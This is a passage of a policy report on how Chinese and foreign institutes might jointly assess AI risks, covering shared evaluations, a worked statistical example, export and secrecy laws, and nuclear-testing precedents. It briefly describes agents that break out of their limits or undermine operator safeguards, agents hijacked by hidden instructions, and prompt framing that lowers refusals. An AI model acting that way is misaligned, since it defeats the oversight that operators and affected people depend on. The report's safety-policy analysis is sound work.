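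| Infrastructure | Possible, though probably a small effect | Possible, though easier to detect on a shared system | Depends on the national systems involved | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Real if the partners share ways of getting the most out of a model | Serious for subjects such as cyberattacks | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

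Verification suits cooperation because it can be limited to checking a claim. If a developer says it did not train a model on a certain collection of pathogen data, an inspector needs a method that confirms or refutes that statement, but does not need to learn what else is in the training data. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

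A partner could build a secret flaw into the tools and later use it to fake compliance. To prevent this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find faults. Another risk is that inspectors could learn about a data centre's security while counting its chips.

Protocols are relatively safe to share for a simpler reason. They mostly contain what both sides already know, so a common definition of an AI incident or an agreed format for test reports reveals very little. But a protocol that is safe to share may also have little substance.

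Evaluations are riskier to share because they can reveal how to get a model to perform at its best. Telling earlier models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A better technique for getting a model to write exploits would directly help an attacker. A precise score for a dangerous skill would also help someone trying to build that skill measure their progress.

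Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why rivals need not avoid evaluations: shared methods would let countries build on each other's results, and tests for false or biased content reveal few national secrets. Verification is harder to use in the near term. They describe existing formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, as badly underdeveloped for language models. Methods for checking the use of computing hardware are also at an early stage.

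David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured an AI commitment, the Associated Press reported. With current verification methods, he may be right about many kinds of commitment. That is a reason to develop better methods before signing any agreement that depends on them.

The study's ratings are reasoned judgements and were not tested on a real project between rivals. The study did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest may not be the most useful. It also assessed broad categories, so a badly designed verification project could be more dangerous than a harmless evaluation. None of its authors worked at a Chinese institution, and Chinese security officials might rank the risks quite differently, for example by treating any visit to a data centre as unacceptable.

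### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a Chinese and a British institute give the same open-weight model the same 100 cyber tasks. The Chinese institute records 30 successes and the British one 45. No institute has reported such a result.

Each score is partly luck, because a different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that scores 83 out of 100. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of scores that similar sets of questions could plausibly produce, is 74 to 89. The same method gives ranges of about 22 to 40 and 36 to 55 for the two institutes' scores.

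These ranges overlap slightly, but that doesn't show that the gap is luck. The institutes need the uncertainty of the difference itself. If they treat the two sets of results as independent, its standard error is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 15-point gap is roughly 2 to 28 points, or about 1.96 standard errors either side. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or very large. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 700 tasks per institute, and expert-written cyber tasks are expensive.

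The institutes can do better because they used the same tasks. They should match the results one by one and count how often only one of them recorded a success. Tasks on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap. If *b* is the number that only the Chinese institute recorded as solved, and *c* the number that only the British institute did, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (c − b)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100

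Two different patterns could produce the same totals of 30 and 45:

| | Both record success | Only the Chinese institute | Only the British institute | Neither | Range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks solved | 28 | 2 | 17 | 53 | 7 to 23 points |
| Different tasks solved | 5 | 25 | 40 | 30 | About 0 to 31 points |

In the first pattern, the British institute records successes on nearly all the tasks where the Chinese institute does, and on 17 more. The gap is clearly more than luck, and something about the British test probably made success easier in general. In the second, the institutes agree on only five successes, fewer than the 13 or 14 expected if their results were unrelated. That would suggest that their set-ups suited different kinds of task, which the totals alone would not show.

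Matching still doesn't identify the cause. Several ordinary differences could turn 30 into 45 without any change in the model:

- **Attempts.** Suppose the model has an even chance on 60 of the tasks and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each task it will solve about 30. If the British institute allows two attempts and counts either success, it will record about 45.
- **Scoring.** The Chinese institute might count only a complete break-in, while the British one also counts crashing the program. Kimi K3's ExploitBench results show how much this can matter, since it scored 32 per cent overall but never gained full control.
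- **Prompts.** The Chinese prompt might make the model refuse 15 tasks that it could have done. The British prompt might explain that the exercise is an authorised security test.
- **Tools.** A fault in the Chinese test machines could spoil 15 of the 70 failed tasks, or about 21 per cent. That is within the range for machine faults in the network's third exercise, although agents there could still have solved the affected tasks another way.

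Institutes testing the same model may run it in different ways. They sometimes use a compressed version that needs less hardware, or rent the model from a company that limits how much text it can process. NAAIMES warns that such choices can noticeably change a model's abilities, and recommends checking early results against published scores.

To find the cause, the Chinese and British institutes could each rerun the tasks with the other's settings. If both get about 45 with the British settings, the settings explain the gap. The institutes could then change one setting at a time to see which ones matter. If their scores still differ under the same settings, they should look for differences in the model copies, the machines or the people scoring the answers.

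### What to agree before testing

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to untangle later. The two institutes should agree in writing on:

- the question the test should answer, and the decision it should inform;
- the exact model version, where it will run, and whether its safeguards are on;
- the tasks and languages, with separate tasks for practice and for the final score;
- the prompts, tools, internet access, temperature and limits on time or text;
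- the number of attempts, and how to combine them into one score;
- the scoring rules, and how people will check any judge model;
- the size of gap that would matter, and therefore how many tasks they need;
- the logs each will keep, and who may publish or see the results first.

Testers need separate practice tasks because they usually adjust their prompts until a model performs well. If they do this on the same tasks used for the reported score, that score will be too high. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks untouched for the final test.

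A prompt that suits one model can limit another's performance, so identical prompts aren't always the fairest choice. NAAIMES recommends keeping scoring the same in every case, but allowing prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. Chinese and foreign institutes could test both ways. Using identical prompts and settings would check whether they measure alike, while letting each institute choose its own would show whether one is better at bringing out a model's abilities. The second test is more sensitive, because the institute with the weaker results would want to know how the other got better ones.

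### What to keep private

NAAIMES members have not settled how much testers should disclose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the question as still open after the San Diego meeting. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. If the two institutes need to be selective with their allies, they will certainly need to be selective with China.

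ISED proposes three levels of disclosure: one for the public, a fuller one for trusted bodies, and one for the developer, who may need details of a flaw to fix it. Its examples of trusted bodies include the network's members. A Chinese institute is outside that group, so a foreign partner would probably have to start by sharing only what it would tell the public, then add items one at a time.

The institutes can usually share the purpose of a test, the way they built and checked the tasks, the settings, the total scores with their uncertainty, and a few harmless examples. They should keep private:

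- questions and answers that explain how to make weapons or break into systems;
- working jailbreaks and the best techniques for getting dangerous help from a model;
- the weights and trade secrets of closed models;
- details of power grids, hospitals or other real systems on which a test is modelled;
- a reserve of unused tasks, so that no developer can train on all of them.

Findings about newly discovered software flaws need different treatment. If a Chinese model breaks into real software during a test using such a flaw, the software's maker needs enough detail to fix it, possibly before either government publishes anything.

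This list conflicts with the advice to compare results task by task, because an institute can't compare results on tasks it has never seen. The partners could address this by using two sets of tasks. They would first run a shared set of harmless tasks, adjusting their procedure until their results agree. Each would then use the same procedure on its own secret tasks and exchange only the totals. Any gap between the totals would then be less likely to come from a difference in procedure, though the secret tasks might still differ in difficulty.

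A small first trial could use Cybench, an open-weight model and Inspect, subject to the legal limits on technical exchange. Cybench's problems are public, so using them would reveal neither side's secrets. Some models may have been trained on the answers, which would make their scores a poor measure of skill. That would matter much less here, because the trial would test whether both institutes get the same result from the same model.

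## What political and institutional barriers limit Chinese participation?

Asia Society argues that in both China and the United States, the people who can test AI models have little authority, while the agencies with authority lack the skill to test them. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap", a term Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also uses. A Chinese and an American institute could run the same public hacking tasks on a downloadable model within weeks, but someone in each government would have to approve the contact, and someone would have to act if the model did alarmingly well.

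One view is that a government needs five things to negotiate over frontier AI: technical evaluation, national-security review, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomacy, and access to its top leaders. No agency in Washington or Beijing has all five. Few agencies anywhere combine so much, and whether the agencies that each have some of the five work together may matter more than whether one agency has them all.

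### Testers and authority in Washington

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it examine their models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't block or delay a release.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Brookings points out that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, has only a consultative role. The Treasury has little experience in AI policy, and the NSA is an intelligence agency, which makes it an awkward participant in early talks with China.

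The gap is narrower for nuclear risks, where the testers belong to the department that maintains US nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society.

CAISI's position weakened during 2026. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented the executive order, though CAISI and Britain's AISI still published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CAISI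 officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the same story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of that story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, far less than AISI's.

Direct access to the White House could give CAISI's testers some of the influence they lack, but it would also give a Chinese partner more reason to doubt that CAISI would report a result that embarrassed the administration.

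The centre is also now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order had directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Even so, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. Under the definition in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a "control incident" occurs when an agent undermines its operator's rules or safeguards by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. American testers and security officials have therefore agreed on a definition that they could offer for the US–China incident channel, which still lacks one. But the definition would leave out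 agents that an outsider has hijacked with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat their actions as instructed. A Chinese hospital would want warnings about those agents too.

### Testers and authority in Beijing

In China, the institutes that test models can't compel companies to cooperate, and the diplomats can't direct the regulators. Chinese testers also seem to have weaker links with developers than CAISI does. Asia Society found no sign that they work inside Chinese companies the way CAISI's staff have worked with American ones.

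Threat assessments from CAC may nevertheless reach China's top leaders quickly, because Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, also sits on the party commission above CAC. CAC can draw on technical expertise through TC260, which Geopolitechs describes as CAC's main way of keeping its influence over AI while it holds back from issuing new binding rules.

Responsibility at the top is more divided. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and He Lifeng handles trade talks with the United States. If He Lifeng promised Bessent that Chinese companies would submit models for testing, he would need the support of colleagues who control other parts of the system.

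### Is mistrust the better explanation?

CAISI tested Kimi K3 with AISI in the middle of its own political difficulties, which suggests that a lack of authority is not the main obstacle to working with foreign institutes. To run a parallel test of an open-weight model with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAISI would need permission to deal with a Chinese institution, but not much more legal power.

Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI staff, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety specialists even at international meetings that both attended. Singer and colleagues partly predicted this in June 2025, when they named hawkish attitudes in both countries and uncertainty over CAISI's future as obstacles for CnAISDA. Mistrust therefore explains the lack of technical contact better than the gap does.

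The gap is more useful for explaining what happens after leaders agree. Trump and Xi approved an incident channel in September, but two months later neither government had publicly named anyone to staff it. We would expect this delay if no agency was clearly responsible for the subject, although the two sides may not have been in a hurry.

Asia Society also attributes the lapse of the 2024 Geneva talks to the gap, arguing that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them instead of bodies with technical expertise. The change of president seems at least as good an explanation. CAISI had plenty of expertise, and the new administration still removed its head. The missing capacity in Washington is therefore partly a result of political choices.

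### What American law restricts

American exporters need a licence to send an organisation on the US Entity List any goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. Asia Society identifies only one of CnAISDA's founders, BAAI, as listed. The rules generally don't cover information that is already public, so an American tester could read BAAI's papers, download its models and recommend published test code, but might need a licence to send it unpublished code or explain an unpublished technique. A British institute has more freedom, though the rules can also apply to American technology abroad.

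In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together hold at least half the shares (Cui, 2025, *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*). The US government suspended the extension for a year that November under a trade truce, so a foreign institute would have to check whether the extension is in force before working with a company that BAAI partly owns.

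The Pentagon's separate list of companies that it links to China's military now includes Alibaba and Tencent (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lists like these can discourage contact that is still legal. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to meet without fearing trouble over future travel.

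**Chips and rented computing power.** The US Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an interim rule of November 2026 makes a large exception for AI chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

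Testing one model usually takes far fewer than 750 chips, so the rule would seldom stop a joint test directly. It could still affect where the test takes place. Singapore is one of the more plausible neutral hosts, but advanced chips shipped there now require a licence unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting conditions.

The United States can cut off foreign testers' access to American models at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials feared that foreign adversaries or criminals would get round Fable 5's safeguards. The United States later lifted the limits, according to *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* in the Vietnamese news outlet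 Báo Quảng Ninh. Chinese testers gained little when the limits were lifted, because Anthropic restricts access in China. A Chinese institute planning a long study of an American model would have to allow for the risk of losing access partway through.

### What Chinese law restricts

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. The list was still a draft in late November, but exporters already have to register exports of these technologies with the commerce ministry.

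For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights and unpublished details such as source code, architecture and important training checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model). According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
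- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition, but four, including Kimi K3, met the second. The third is the hardest to predict because the draft does not name a ranking organisation and rankings often disagree.

Foreign institutes would keep some of their present access. The controls would not apply to weights that are already public, and the ministry has promised automatic licences for some open-source exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the controls would not cover use through a website, an app or a programming interface either. So AISI could keep testing Kimi K3, and could test a new model that Moonshot offered as an online service. Moonshot would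 probably need a licence before AISI could run an unreleased checkpoint on its own machines.

Cyber tests could be harder to share. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and evades defences above certain thresholds, and would require a licence for some tools that find software flaws. It is unclear whether these rules would cover a benchmark or a testing agent. A Chinese institute might find that a model is dangerous but be unable to give a foreign partner the tools it used.

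The controls may already be changing what companies release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba also released its latest Qwen model without the weights. Withholding the weights should make misuse harder, but it means that foreign assessors can no longer examine every leading Chinese model without the developer's help.

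China's data and secrecy laws are most likely to affect the records that only developers have, such as logs of customers trying to misuse a chatbot. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it sends "important data" abroad. The CAC defines this broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Logs of attempted attacks on a power grid could easily qualify.

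The state secrets law, which China revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. An institute under a ministry might classify an unpublished test result as a work secret. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" but does not define the phrase. None of these laws forbids scientific cooperation, but researchers have to guess which results they can safely share, and sharing nothing is usually the safest choice.

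### Washington's reasons for mistrust

American officials worry about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington debated whether Chinese companies had copied American models this way, and Bessent suggested sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards, Xiao writes. The worry is relevant to joint risk assessment because a test that included a closed American model would give the Chinese side thousands of that model's answers.

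It would be best to begin testing with models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, since testing K3 reveals nothing new about an American model. If K3 did learn from American models, that would be another reason to test it, because it could have picked up their abilities without their safeguards. As for sanctions, an article in Lawfare argues that tighter export controls make Chinese companies more dependent on state resources. The companies would then have more reason to serve the government's priorities, including catching up by copying.

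**Cyber operations.** The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Criminals can download DeepSeek without Beijing's help, so these attacks are mainly an argument for testing such models and improving their safeguards. The more serious objection is that a Chinese institute that learned better ways to measure hacking skill might pass them to the Chinese state hackers who have targeted American infrastructure.

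Neither side can give a convincing assurance about that. The two sides could leave the most sensitive cyber work until later and start with biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, which Asia Society says may be the easiest area for technical exchange. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model properly without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily take this as an attempt to use talks to obtain American technology. The researchers are right that proper assessment requires access, and CAISI negotiated access to five American developers' models for the same reason. But comparing test methods on an open-weight model doesn't require access to anyone's closed systems, so American officials could agree to that and refuse access to closed models. They would have better grounds for suspicion if a Chinese institute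 insisted on seeing closed models first.

### Beijing's reasons for mistrust

A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington sees AI safety and staying ahead of China as the same policy. In September Xiao advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The Commerce Department announced its chip rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who also leads the AI talks with China, then told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

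China has responded with its own suspicions. Its national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model.

Washington has also restricted American companies and friendly countries, which helps answer the charge that safety is only a pretext for its controls. The June order cut off an American developer's foreign customers, and the chip rule requires licences for Singapore and Brazil. China now cites safety for its own controls, which its commerce ministry says will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. One of China's thresholds, 10²⁶ operations, also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. If China's controls can serve both safety and national advantage, American controls can too, but this won't persuade Beijing that the chip rules are harmless.

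Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to risk frameworks that the United States defines alone, and the objection is fair when applied to existing rules. Under the June executive order, security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so Chinese assessors can't see the American threshold. The international network of AI safety institutes also wrote its testing guidance without China.

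The concern is less persuasive for a test that nobody has designed yet, because a Chinese institute could propose the tasks, check the code and refuse to sign a report it disagreed with. CAICT is already promoting an alternative, an initiative it launched in Geneva in July that invites organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks.

Cai also argues that AI governance can't belong to a few technological powers and has to include developing countries. At the United Nations, a Chinese diplomat went further, accusing "a certain country" of coercing others into using its digital infrastructure and leaving AI governance to a handful of companies, according to Colville in *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle*. Developing countries do have a stake, since attackers can use a downloaded model against hospitals in any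 country, and poorer countries may have fewer people to defend them.

A forum of 193 governments can't run a test, and few countries have the staff to do it. The testing network has ten members, including Kenya, and Beijing has accepted an even smaller group by agreeing to a dialogue with Washington alone. Beijing's own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has 29 founding members and aims to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Trivium China (2026) calls China's record with such bodies patchy and notes that it has abandoned several. A small group could do the testing and publish the methods and results for everyone else, which would meet much of the concern.

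### Who could remove each barrier

| Barrier | Type | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI's place on the Entity List | Legal prohibition, with exceptions | The US Commerce Department and the other agencies that decide on listings |
| Limits on chips and rented computing power | Legal prohibition without a licence | The Commerce Department, probably with the Treasury's agreement |
| China's draft controls on weights and cyber tools | Legal prohibition, partly still a proposal | The commerce and science ministries, in the final list |
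| Limits on sending data and test records out of China | Legal prohibition in some cases | CAC for data; secrecy officials for protected results |
| CAISI's small budget and lack of a permanent head | Missing capacity | Congress for the money; the administration for the appointment |
| No Chinese body with both testing skill and power over developers | Missing capacity | China's party leadership and State Council |
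| No known staff for the incident channel | Missing capacity | Bessent and He Lifeng |
| CAISI's halt to publication | Political choice | The White House and the Commerce Department |
| Little contact between American and Chinese testers | Political choice | The White House and its counterparts in Beijing |
| Closed American models unavailable in China | Company policy, with political pressure behind it | Anthropic and OpenAI, within US law |

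The legal prohibitions allow a first trial with public tasks, published software and an open-weight model, provided that the Chinese partner is not on the Entity List, but the trial lacks political permission. Sharing unreleased models and company records would probably require a licence or official approval in China, even if both governments wanted it.

Some of the American barriers may soon be harder to remove. Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Commerce Department can amend its own rule in exchange for a Chinese concession, but only Congress can change a law. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have promised to investigate how the administration handled chip exports, which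 could make any such exchange politically damaging.

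## When does engagement lead to a common understanding of risk?

Even without the legal and political barriers, Chinese and foreign assessors could meet for years and still disagree about which models are dangerous. A common understanding of risk can mean four things. People agree on terms when they use a word such as "incident" for the same events, and on evidence when they accept the same findings. They agree on a threshold when they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk in the same place, and on a response when they would take the same action on a model that crosses that line.

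Suppose a British and a Chinese institute both accept that a model can write working exploits for 12 of 40 browser flaws. They agree on the evidence, but they may disagree on the threshold, with one raising the alarm at 10 flaws and the other at 20. Even if both would raise it at 10, one government might delay the model's release while the other only asked the company for a report.

Agreement on terms is the easiest kind to overestimate, because two official texts can use the same word with different meanings. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. "Incident" is just as ambiguous. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the US–China incident channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion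 or a market crash.

| | Terms | Evidence | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima nuclear understanding, 2024 | Partial: no definition of human control | None exchanged in public | Clear: a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Chemical safety workshops, 2025 and 2026 | Good on chemical weapons, weak on AI | Presentations, but no known joint test | None for AI models | Exercises in 2026, with no published result |
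| Chinese company commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Similar to foreign ones, but "frontier risks" undefined | Little about individual companies | None | None |

The Lima agreement shows that agreement doesn't have to begin with evidence. The US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and there is no public sign that their governments compared technical findings first. Neither president wanted a machine to make that decision, so the position was easy to accept. The exact terms are less clear, because Bucknall and colleagues say the two sides also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, which goes further than the public statement.

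McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear weapons are probably a "class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI elsewhere in its armed forces. A written version of what Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be good evidence against this view, but neither government has published one.

### The chemical safety workshops

In June 2025, China and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, held a four-day workshop in Shanghai on AI and chemical safety. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records 39 participants from 28 countries, 13 presentations and two site visits.

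The participants already shared a vocabulary for chemical weapons, because the treaty defines them. They discussed how AI drug-discovery tools could also help someone create toxic chemicals, and they saw an online tool that plans how to make known and unknown compounds. An assessor would want to know whether such a tool can plan a route to a nerve agent, and how much it adds to what a chemist could find in a library. The OPCW's account mentions no test of this kind, or level of capability that would call for precautions. Much of the programme was about faster research, safer factories and training for developing countries.

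China held another workshop on the subject in Hangzhou in September 2026. It drew nearly 50 participants from 31 countries and included tabletop exercises, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency, so they have to say what they would do. That could lead to agreement on responses, but the city's account doesn't describe the scenarios or any conclusions.

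An OPCW working group of scientists had a better chance of agreeing on evidence, since its job was to review what AI can do. It held its second meeting in Shanghai a few days after the 2025 workshop (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). In its final report, the group thanks the European Union and the United States for funding and China for hosting (OPCW, 2026). The United States and China thus supported the same study of AI risks at a time when they had no bilateral dialogue on AI.

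However, the OPCW has political disputes too. In November 2025, the Chinese diplomat Wang Daxue complained that "politicization and division" were threatening its tradition of deciding by consensus (China Daily, 2025). China's arms control white paper mentioned the Shanghai workshop that same month, but there is no public sign that any Chinese regulator changed how it tests models for chemical risks as a result.

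### What Chinese companies promised and did

The 17 companies that signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments in December 2024 promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) gives an English summary. The Carnegie Endowment noted strong similarities to international industry promises. An important difference for risk assessment is that the Seoul commitments include setting thresholds for intolerable risk, while the Chinese ones include testing but don't specify what result should stop a release.

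CAICT and its partners issued a revised version in July 2025 that added promises to assess misuse in high-risk settings and to take part in international dialogue. Concordia AI found that it left "frontier" risks undefined and dropped earlier references to AI agents and robots. Five more companies signed, including ZTE and Honor, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek accepts the new promises.

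It is hard to know how far the companies have kept their commitments. The commitments' website describes 43 common practices, but too generally to show what any one company does. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and test verification, according to the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss. It has since tested many Chinese models but, according to ChinAI, anonymises most of the results. Its tests of coding models, including some from the signatories Alibaba and DeepSeek, found weak safeguards more than half a year after the companies signed.

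The record on the Seoul commitments is worse. In 2025 AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled them, although it called compliance patchy worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that have published fuller safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. Even those frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

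Some companies have become more careful. AI Safety in China reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that ByteDance had a new safety department. A staged release is the kind of response that crossing a threshold should trigger. But we could count it as a kept commitment only if we knew that Z.ai had decided beforehand which test result would require it. Pressure from regulators or worry about bad publicity could explain it equally well.

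### Soviet–American exchanges on nuclear testing

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They agreed on a design for a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations, and their governments began negotiating a ban that autumn. But new American tests soon suggested that the network would have more trouble telling small underground explosions from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the Geneva conclusions, and when scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, they couldn't agree. By then the technical findings had political consequences, because a less reliable network meant more foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

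The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground. McGuire stresses that this treaty and the hotline between Washington and Moscow came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and says that earlier nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to compromise, but McGuire overstates the failure of the earlier talks. Both countries had already signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

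In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had no shared way of measuring whether a test exceeded the limit. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves that reached distant stations, and the Reagan administration concluded that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed. They argued that the rock beneath the Soviet site weakened the waves less than the rock beneath Nevada did, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size.

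In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up American seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The United States preferred to calculate the size of an explosion from how fast its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic instruments. They used both methods, and in 1990 they agreed on inspection rules that allowed both. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty then entered into force.

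Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. It clearly helped with the technical argument. The political change is harder to attribute to it, because Mikhail Gorbachev had already made Soviet policy more open to inspections, and without him the experiment might never have taken place.

### The US–China laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began formal exchanges in the mid-1990s. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They kept to unclassified subjects, such as how to verify a test ban and how to guard and track nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

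China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, while the exchanges were under way. The exchanges may have made Chinese weapons scientists more comfortable with verification, but China had also just finished a series of tests and was under heavy diplomatic pressure, so the timing does not show that the exchanges led it to sign.

The exchanges collapsed in 1998 and 1999, mostly because of events outside them. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox began by investigating transfers of satellite technology and went on to allege that China had stolen American warhead designs. Los Alamos dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, amid suspicion of espionage. He later pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors never proved that he had spied for China. Congress restricted foreign visits to the laboratories. In May 1999 American aircraft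 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and Beijing suspended arms control talks.

The fear of espionage was understandable, because weapons laboratories hold secrets that rivals want. But specialists still dispute how much China gained by theft, and the suspicion ended work on securing nuclear material, which had benefited both countries. AI testers who compare findings on cyber skills would face the same suspicion, however carefully they chose their topics.

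### Six proposed conditions

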